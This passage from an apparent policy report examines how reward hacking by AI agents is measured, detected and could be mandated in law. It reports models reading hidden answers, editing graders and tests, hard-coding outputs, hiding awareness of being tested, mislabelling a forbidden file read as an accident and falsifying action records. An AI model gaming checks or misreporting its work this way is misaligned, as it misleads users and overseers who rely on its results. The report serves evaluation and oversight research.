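where x is a row's measured features, β is a set of fixed weights and b is an offset specific to the group. An honest model can learn only βᵀx. But the public test data contain the same groups as the training data, so an agent can look up b and get a better score. The advantage disappears on new groups. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on this task and in 57.1% across all three. One could object that the researchers had told them to maximise the public score. In half the runs, however, the instructions warned against exactly this kind of overlap, and the overall rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

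### Planted loopholes

If evaluators plant a loophole, they can set up the test to record each use of it automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Depending on the game, an agent could open a hidden file containing the answer, exploit a bug in the rules, or read or edit its opponent's instructions. In each trial, one of twelve models played three games in a row, and the trial counted as a hack if the model used the loophole in any of them. Average rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate with one loophole was a poor guide to its rate with another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but opened hidden answers in only 10%.

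*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. The researchers added a folder named "admin" that held the solution and the grader's tests, and the operating system logged any access to those files. With no added instruction, reward hacking rates ranged from 22.7% for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 2,225 runs, covering five models and five sets of instructions, cost about $2,500.

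An outsider can check a logged access without trusting anyone's judgement, but the access may not be a hack. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and the note in the folder explained the files' purpose without expressly forbidding anyone to read them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its solution to them, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. This counts the same as secret copying in the log. The log also doesn't record the use of any loophole that the researchers did not plant. Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking, which is true only if every access counts as a hack.

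### Watching the grader

Tampering leaves traces that software can detect. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) took a digital fingerprint of the grading program before and after each run, and compared the score it reported with the score from an untouched copy that the agent could not reach. They tested two small open models on three machine-learning tasks (credit risk, image recognition and sentence sentiment). The agents tried to alter the grader in about half of the runs. No attempt succeeded when the researchers used the copy's score, but runs took 25% to 31% longer.

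The 50% figure is weak evidence about frontier models because the experiment used small models and pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, one of which may have produced most of the attempts. The scripted attacks were more useful. They showed that evaluators need to protect both the grader and the test data, since protecting only one left the other exposed. The detectors raised no false alarms on a dummy agent that changed nothing, but that is an easy check. A harder one is whether they flag honest edits. In the *EvilGenie* tests, for example, Gemini several times deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

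*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) extended this kind of monitoring to the whole record of a run. It uses fixed rules to search the logs for six kinds of exploit, such as reading leaked answers, altering the grader and skipping required steps. The tasks involve processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. All can be solved honestly, and the shortcuts come from how evaluators ordinarily lay out files. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

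DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. After that initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. The gap between the two models appeared in all four kinds of task and is far too large to be due to chance. It fits the other evidence that reinforcement learning increases cheating, but the comparison cannot isolate the cause because all of the models' later training differed.

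### Review by people and models

A reviewer can recognise new exploits, while fixed rules catch only those that somebody thought of. Gabor and colleagues compared model reviewers with hidden tests and with checks for edited files, using 154 hard contest problems on which an agent could easily read or change the tests. People then examined the cases that any method flagged. On the 145 clear problems, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini tool in none. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and the Gemini tool in two.

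Model reviewers did best. On clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one and had no known misses. But the data contained only 12 hacks, and nobody read most of the unflagged solutions. The definition of reward hacking affected the results more than the choice of reviewer did. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Sonnet 4's solutions as reward hacking, or 25.3% when the definition included rough solutions that happened to suit the tests.

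Reviewers catch fewer cheats in complicated work. When Zhong and colleagues gave known cheats to Claude reviewers, the reviewers caught 86% to 89% on contest problems but only 42% to 65% in large software projects. In one case they missed, the agent had followed an incorrect test and explained this as keeping the program compatible with older versions. Asking a reviewer several times and taking the majority answer, as the *hungry hungry reward hackers* detector does with GPT-5, reduces random errors but not mistakes the reviewer makes consistently. Agreement between different reviewers likewise doesn't rule out mistakes they share. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of runs, yet on one task the first found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the second in 21.0%.

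Human review is slow, and people disagree about what counts as reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that tried to read answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure that it was cheating. METR looked for suspiciously high scores, had a model read the transcripts, and then checked the results of both methods by hand. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two hacks, the model found two more, and the score check found one more. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. Multiplying the two methods' totals (3 and 4) and dividing by the overlap (2) gives an estimate of about six hacks, of which METR had found five. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently. A subtle hack would probably escape both, so the true number could be higher.

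Solvable tasks with planted loopholes are the best basis for a required test, because outsiders can verify how many loopholes a model exploits. Models should also look for unplanned hacks, with humans confirming what they find. Developers should report results on impossible tasks separately, since an average over possible and impossible tasks would depend mostly on the proportion of each.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about ability

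Rogero notes that *ImpossibleBench* and Cursor's audit generally found more cheating by more capable models, with exceptions for Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* and GPT models in Cursor's audit, while *SpecBench* found the opposite. The results differ partly because *SpecBench* also counts unfinished work, which more capable models produce less often, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheats, which take skill.

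A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. If an AI model cheats only when it is stuck, its observed rate of cheating is the share of tasks on which it gets stuck, times the chance that it then tries to cheat, times the chance that the cheat works. The figures below are invented and compare two models with the same tendency to cheat.

| Tasks | Model | Stuck | Tries to cheat | Cheat works | Observed rate |
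|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Weaker | 80% | 30% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Solvable | Abler | 20% | 30% | 90% | 5.4% |
| Impossible | Weaker | 100% | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Impossible | Abler | 100% | 30% | 90% | 27.0% |

The abler model looks slightly better on solvable tasks and far worse on impossible ones, although its propensity is no different.

Real results partly fit this. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, probably because a complicated project is also harder to cheat in. But hacking has causes other than being stuck. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, when many agents would hardly have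 tried to do the task honestly.

Training also affects how often a model cheats, independently of its ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of Thaman's tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Cheating also varies with the difficulty of the work, so a regulator should ask for results at each level of difficulty. Gabor and colleagues saw rates fall across successive Anthropic reasoning models but warned that the models might now be cheating on harder tasks instead. Results on a fixed set of tasks will tend to improve as the tasks become easy for newer models.

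### How instructions and tools change the rate

METR added different instructions to one optimisation task and ran o3 20 times with each. It counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
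| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 88%, and a result of 95% with a true rate from 75% to almost 100%. These ranges are too wide to establish that asking for intended methods made o3 hack more often, but the results do establish that none of these instructions came close to stopping it.

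More recent models respond better, but how much depends on what the instruction gives away. These are rates from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*:

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
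| Do not open solution or test files | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

A developer that named the loophole in its test instructions could truthfully report a rate of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers do not know the loopholes in advance and can only give a general warning, so the second row is closest to real use. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

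The same wording can also work much better on one kind of task than another. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on impossible contest problems, but only from 66% to 54% on impossible repairs to large projects. Letting the model stop and ask for human help on those repairs cut the rate from 54% to 9%. The harness can also matter. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating with more elaborate harnesses, but Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect when they switched two models to a different harness.

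### Counting runs and correcting for errors

Suppose a developer reports no hacks in 300 independent runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

When a test finds no hacks, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. A claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a hack. Thaman reports a rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval that allows a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that upper limit, a customer running 100,000 similar tasks would see about 1,300 hacks.

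The calculation depends on the runs being independent. Thirty attempts at each of ten tasks make 300 runs, but they reveal little about an eleventh task. In METR's tests, o3 hacked in every run of one research task but in only 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broader set of tasks. Runs that share a memory are not independent either. In the Wordle trials of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again in later games. Developers should therefore use many different tasks before repeating any, and calculate uncertainty across tasks as well as runs.

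Detector errors matter most when hacking is rare. If 2% of 10,000 runs involve hacking, a detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs will flag 180 hacks and 490 honest runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or 27%, and the raw figure of 6.7% is more than three times the true rate. If f is the share of runs flagged, c the share of hacks caught and e the share of honest runs wrongly flagged, the corrected rate is

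p = (f − e) / (c − e) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

These error rates are realistic. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5, and that METR's model reviewer missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. A reviewer with those error rates would flag about 15 of the 18 hacks and about 35 honest runs.

When hacking is rare, small errors in the detector's false-alarm rate change the formula's estimate substantially. If the detector really flags 6% of honest runs instead of 5%, the estimate drops from 2% to 0.8%, and if it flags 4%, the estimate rises to 3.1%. A safer method is to have people check every flag to remove the false alarms, then divide the number of confirmed hacks by the share of hacks that the detector catches, which gives 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200.

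That share has to be measured on runs already known to contain hacks, such as passes on impossible tasks. A small sample of unflagged runs is not enough. Thaman checked 50 and found no missed hacks, but by the calculation above, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still be hacks, which is close to the benchmark's average exploit rate of 6.5%. Thaman also gives a "false-positive rate" of 6%, which is the share of flags that were wrong (3 of 50). In the formula, e is the share of honest runs wrongly flagged, so using Thaman's 6% as e would give the wrong answer. Anyone reporting a false-positive rate has to specify which of these two shares they mean.

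### Coverage of biology and cybersecurity

None of these benchmarks is designed for biology or cybersecurity. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* includes a few relevant tasks, such as assembling DNA, designing a protein, cracking a password-protected archive and repairing a security flaw. It gives no separate rates for them, and with one run per task under each instruction, it has too few runs to support any. One transcript does show the danger, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed not to open test files during the protein task but read one, called this an accident, and used it to determine part of the sequence.

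Other tests cover cybersecurity better than biology. METR includes cybersecurity tasks in HCAST, and UK AISI has published rates of attempted cheating on its own cyber tests. No comparable figure exists for biology, so a developer could comply with a general testing duty and still tell a vaccine maker nothing about how the model behaves in biology. Planted loopholes look like the quickest way to get one. Roth and colleagues generated all 89 of their environments with a script that converts existing tasks, and biologists could supply tasks to convert.

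### What a required report must state

The table below sets out a minimum specification and compares it with STREAM, a standard that researchers published in 2025 for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

| Item | What the developer must state | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number, source, field and difficulty; which are solvable; examples | Asks for the number of items and an example |
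| Runs | Number per task, exclusions, and a 95% interval | Asks for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Harness | Model version, tools, time limit, number of submissions allowed, safeguards in place | Asks for model version, safeguards and how testers drew out its abilities |
| Prompts | Full wording, with results for no warning and for a general warning | Covers prompting as part of drawing out abilities |
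| Judging rule | What counts as a hack, written before the test; whether failed attempts count | Asks how graders scored answers |
| Detector error | Share of hacks caught, share of honest runs wrongly flagged, and how the developer measured both | Asks whether testers validated automated graders |
| Closed loophole | Hacking and success rates after the developer removes the shortcut | No equivalent |

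The last item shows whether a model could have done the work without cheating. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, but the success rate barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could mostly do the work honestly and had cheated anyway. In Cursor's audit, the score fell sharply, so the original score had overstated the model's ability. The rerun must look for every kind of hack, since a model may switch to another. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from writing code that recognised the tests.

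The judging rule also affects a developer's claims about capability. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting successful hacks as successes would have raised that time to 3 hours 50 minutes.

A compliant entry can be short. For example, a developer might report one attempt at each of 600 solvable tasks, with the prompts and harness in an appendix. Its detector flagged 45 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as hacks. The detector had caught 90% of known hacks in a separate trial, so the estimated rate is 14 ÷ 0.9 ÷ 600, or 2.6%. The interval is roughly 1.4% to 4.3%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 90%. After the developer closed the loopholes, reviewers confirmed 2 hacks, and the success rate did not change.

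System cards have fallen well short of this. Gabor and colleagues examined Anthropic's cards for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are among the more detailed on the subject. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported a reward hacking rate of 5% by hidden tests and 14% by an automated classifier on the same coding tasks. It did not release the tasks, describe the classifier in any detail or publish the classifier's error rates. It also did not make clear whether the 5% was a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. Zhong and colleagues make a similar complaint about the impossible tasks in the card for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic has done better on prompts. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives rates with and without an instruction not to cheat.

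STREAM already covers much of what is missing, including the validation of automated graders. Its main gaps are that it does not define a hack or cover what happens when the loophole closes, because a standard for capability tests needs neither. A regulator could add both to STREAM instead of drafting a new standard, and developers that already follow it for their biology tests would have little new to learn.

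## Preventing the requirement from being gamed

The most serious technical objection to the testing duty is that developers who must publish a reward hacking rate have a reason to lower the number whether or not they change their models' behaviour. A required test is another grader with its own gaps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

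### What any finite test leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, state the objection mathematically. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees neglect work that their employer can't easily measure. Wang and Huang replace the employee with an AI agent whose work has N aspects, such as the correctness, security and readability of a program. The evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among all N aspects, with diminishing returns on each.

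Let wᵢ be the value that the user places on aspect i, and rᵢ the reward that the evaluation gives for it. The agent acts as if the value of aspect i were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, or (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour instead of the user's wishes. An aspect outside the evaluation loses part of its weight and gets nothing in return. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will therefore put less effort into it than the user would want, as long as it gets any effort at all.

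The proof does not show that the loss is large. Suppose a user values two aspects equally, the evaluation gives one its correct weight and omits the other, and the benefit of effort grows with its square root. If λ is 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly, and the user loses about 5% of the possible value. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%. A developer can therefore reduce the loss without changing the test by training a model that depends less on the score (a lower λ).

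The result fails if the evaluation covers every aspect or if the agent ignores the evaluation altogether. It also concerns neglect, which is closer to the unfinished software in *SpecBench* than to tampering with a grader. The harm comes from what a score omits, however many numbers it contains. A single score that weighted every aspect as the user does would give the agent no reason to neglect any of them. This makes one of Wang and Huang's supporting arguments weak, namely that a single overall score is the narrowest kind of evaluation because it has only one dimension.

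Giving agents more tools makes omissions more likely. Wang and Huang assume that tools interact in pairs, so the number of aspects grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 aspects and 20 create 210, so an evaluator whose budget only doubles can cover a smaller share of them. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself. The July agents' attempts to make false solutions look genuine resemble this, though one incident can't establish a capability threshold.

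Developers have limited staff and time, so if the required test covers only programming, they have a reason to neglect cheating by their models on biology tasks. Legislators should therefore expect to revise the test and should not write one fixed benchmark into the statute.

### Training on the test

The simplest way to get a low reward-hacking rate is to train on the benchmark. This can happen by accident, since published tasks end up in training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, among the ways models recognise a test.

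A model can also avoid exploiting one kind of loophole without becoming more honest in general. In peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments with planted loopholes. peralice also gave it a real benchmark task whose grader had accidental flaws, and raised the target score to make honest success harder. Fable 5.2 cheated by moving work outside the part of the program that the grader measured and by tailoring its code to the test data. Overall, it seemed about as likely to exploit weak graders as Claude Opus 5.5, which had done much worse on the planted loopholes. The comparison was quick, but it exposes a weakness in tests that rely only on planted loopholes.

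Evaluators can guard against gaming by keeping the tasks hidden, as Gray Swan does, replacing them regularly and including some with accidental flaws. However, outsiders can't check hidden tasks, and a developer that runs them on its own computers can keep copies. An evaluator can address both problems by retiring each task after one round and then publishing it. The evaluator can also compare how often a model cheats on retired and new tasks. If the rates are 2% on retired tasks and 12% on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the developer has probably trained the model on the retired ones, deliberately or not.

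### Models that recognise a test

Hidden tasks are less useful if a model can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model, as cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues, including two researchers from UK AISI, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether somebody would use the output or score it. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models. Li and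 colleagues treat these results as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think to check while working.

Evaluators also cannot rely on a model to disclose that it has recognized an evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

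More recent figures come from interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Anthropic used them to review transcripts from the behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These results can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures, which were based only on what the model wrote. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the system card gives little information about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

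That objection matters because recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Awareness of a test can even make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

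A required report should therefore state how easily models can tell that a benchmark is a test, alongside the reward hacking rate, as Li and colleagues recommend. It should also measure how this recognition affects behaviour by running matched versions of the same tasks. One version would announce the test, and another would contain the untidy details of real work. The announcement alone is not enough, because if the rate stays the same, the model may be indifferent to tests or may have already recognised this one. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can also try altering it. In one experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, this made a model trained to behave differently in tests behave as it did with real users. For this reason, O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators deeper access, along with stronger monitoring after release.

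### Choosing a favourable harness

Developers can also choose the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI found in preliminary results that its product harness could cut one kind of misconduct more than 100-fold. A developer could report the misconduct rate for its best-protected product and sell the same model to others with fewer protections.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a case where this distinction would matter. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. The partners that most need a reward hacking rate may therefore be using the version that the public test does not cover. Safeguards against misuse are not designed to stop cheating, so the two rates may be close, but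 both versions would have to be tested to find out.

Safeguards can also distort the measured rate of reward hacking. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes a debugging benchmark on which Claude Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in July. A new safety filter had sent nine of the twelve tasks to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. In a reward hacking test, the same filter could make a model appear to cheat less often than it does. If a filter diverts 75 of 100 runs and the model cheats in 5 of the other 25, a developer could report a rate of 5%, even though the model cheated in 20% of the runs that reached it.

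Developers should test both the bare model and each product they sell, and report diverted or refused tasks separately. The bare model's reward hacking rate is useful to partners that build their own harness, and the product's rate is useful to ordinary customers.

### The incentive not to look

If a duty applies only to the cheating a company finds, the company can reduce its obligations by searching less. Two developers might have models that cheat equally often, but only the one that reads its transcripts would have anything to disclose.

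Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents shows how much a developer's findings depend on how thoroughly it searches. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found some that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Anthropic searched more than it had to, but under a badly written law, each extra search could only have added to its liabilities. The fourth incident was also found because of an outside reviewer's request, which is a reason to require outside access.

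The law should require a minimum set of tests, with a stated number of runs, regardless of the results. It can also encourage further testing by having regulators compare developers by the upper end of the confidence interval for their models' reward hacking rate, instead of by the measured rate. Extra runs narrow the interval, so a developer whose model rarely reward hacks gains by testing more.

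A high rate of reward hacking, or a correction to an earlier report, should not count as a violation in itself, or developers will avoid the tests most likely to reveal problems. This protection should not extend to a developer that hides a result or ignores a danger it has found.

### Inoculation prompting and limits on training

Pressure for a low reward hacking rate can also affect how developers train their models. Penalising cheating that shows in the chain of thought can teach a model to hide it. With inoculation prompting, the technique from the MacDiarmid experiment at Anthropic, the developer instead adds an instruction during training that permits the exploit, and removes the instruction before deploying the model.

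The method seems to work because permission changes what the model learns from a successful cheat. Without permission, training strengthens rule-breaking, which can carry over to other misconduct, whereas a permitted cheat is a way of following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the prompts the model will ordinarily receive. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced the spread of misconduct by 75% to 90% in the MacDiarmid experiment. Anthropic has begun using the method to train its commercial models.

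A simple cap on cheating during training would discourage inoculation. *Countdown-Code* reports that two small inoculated models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of training attempts, but almost never did so once the added sentence was removed. A 5% cap would prohibit that training run but allow one in which a model cheated without permission in 4% of attempts, even though that model might be more likely to misbehave later.

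Developers should still measure hacking during training, because a rise in unpermitted cheating is an early warning. They should report permitted and unpermitted cheating separately, and any limit should apply to the finished model under ordinary instructions. Anthropic's latest system card already has a section on reward hacking during training, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

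However, Dubiński and colleagues found that behaviour suppressed by inoculation could return when a prompt resembled the one from training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the resulting models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of responses. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of responses when tested with no special instruction. Adding the inoculating instruction at test time raised the rate to almost 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the behaviour back at substantial rates in some models.

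This could matter to customers who write "never game the tests" in their instructions, although the experiment did not involve reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on fixed examples, not by reinforcement learning as Anthropic did, and found smaller gaps when the training was more like Anthropic's. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, restoring the inoculating instruction produced misconduct in 21.6% of GPT-4.1's responses when the training answers came from another model, and in 11.6% when they came from GPT-4.1 itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

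An evaluator who doesn't know what instruction the developer used is unlikely to guess what might bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produced internal activity close to that produced by the original instruction. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. Developers should therefore give evaluators the inoculating instructions in confidence, since publishing them could give users a trigger. The required test should include those instructions, close variants and their opposites.

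### Letting agents report broken tasks

Another drawback of hidden tasks is that fewer people see them and notice their faults. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether agents would report such faults instead of exploiting them. The trial used nine programming problems from *EvilGenie* with faulty tests. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers, and some had both.

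| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No policy or reporting tool | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, while the other two, both Google Gemini models, continued. The share of problems solved barely changed, from 50.6% to 52.5%, so the agents were not simply giving up. Of their 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault. The tool raised the share of runs in which a reader of the agent's output could have learned of the fault from 38.2% to 48.3%.

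The agents could always have used their answers to report a fault, but they seldom did. Across all five conditions, they raised a concern in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 213. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one cause. Gomez suggests that if a person had read such a report in time, it might also have corrected the agents' false belief that the grader would inspect their methods.

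The results come from nine problems in one benchmark, and hacking on individual problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% without any intervention. Gomez also excluded models that hacked in fewer than 8% of the initial runs, so a typical model would have less room to improve. The policy listed the same exploits that the trial counted, which tends to lower a rate more than a general warning does, and agents given the reporting prompt were told that a report was always preferable to gaming the tests. The trial's strict definition of hacking also included 70 runs in which the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution, more than a third of the hacks in the four main conditions.

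A reporting tool still takes little effort to add to a required test, and it would help evaluators find their own faulty tasks. But it could become another favourable harness if a developer supplied it during the test and left it out of the product, so test reports should include results with and without it. Agents working in groups may also abuse the tool. Gomez cites experiments in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors, and the July agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. A person should therefore verify a reported fault before changing a task or a score.

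## Writing a duty to test and publish into law

Legislators who want every frontier developer to publish a reward hacking rate can build on existing laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025, and the European Union regulates the same kind of model under its AI Act. Each of these laws covers part of reward hacking by implication, though none mentions it.

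### What the state laws already reach

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained one, or begun to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company.

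All of this depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, but nothing reported about it suggests damage near $1 billion. If the vaccine maker's model exploits a fault in its toxicity software, the resulting drug candidate could injure more than 50 people and the law still might not apply, because exploiting a faulty score is not one of the three acts unless a court treats it as evading the user's control.

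Two provisions come closer. The first requires the framework to address risks from internal use, including those from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model that switches off a test or falsifies the record of its work is circumventing oversight, so a cautious developer might decide to measure reward hacking in its internal models. A less cautious developer could argue that the cheating it has seen could never lead to a catastrophe. The second provision requires developers to follow their frameworks, so one that promises reward hacking tests and skips them can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

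The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, so it could try to require developers to report or publish their reward hacking rates without a new statute. That wording does not clearly allow the office to order a test, however. A rule must also serve the purpose of the Act, which is mostly about catastrophic risk. A rule about cheating by internal models would therefore be easier to defend than one about everyday programming shortcuts, which developers could plausibly challenge.

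Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 and added an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and publication duties. If the framework omits reward hacking, the auditor has nothing to check on that subject. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed Act, developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This would make reward hacking rates much easier to compare if the summaries included them.

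### Europe and Australia

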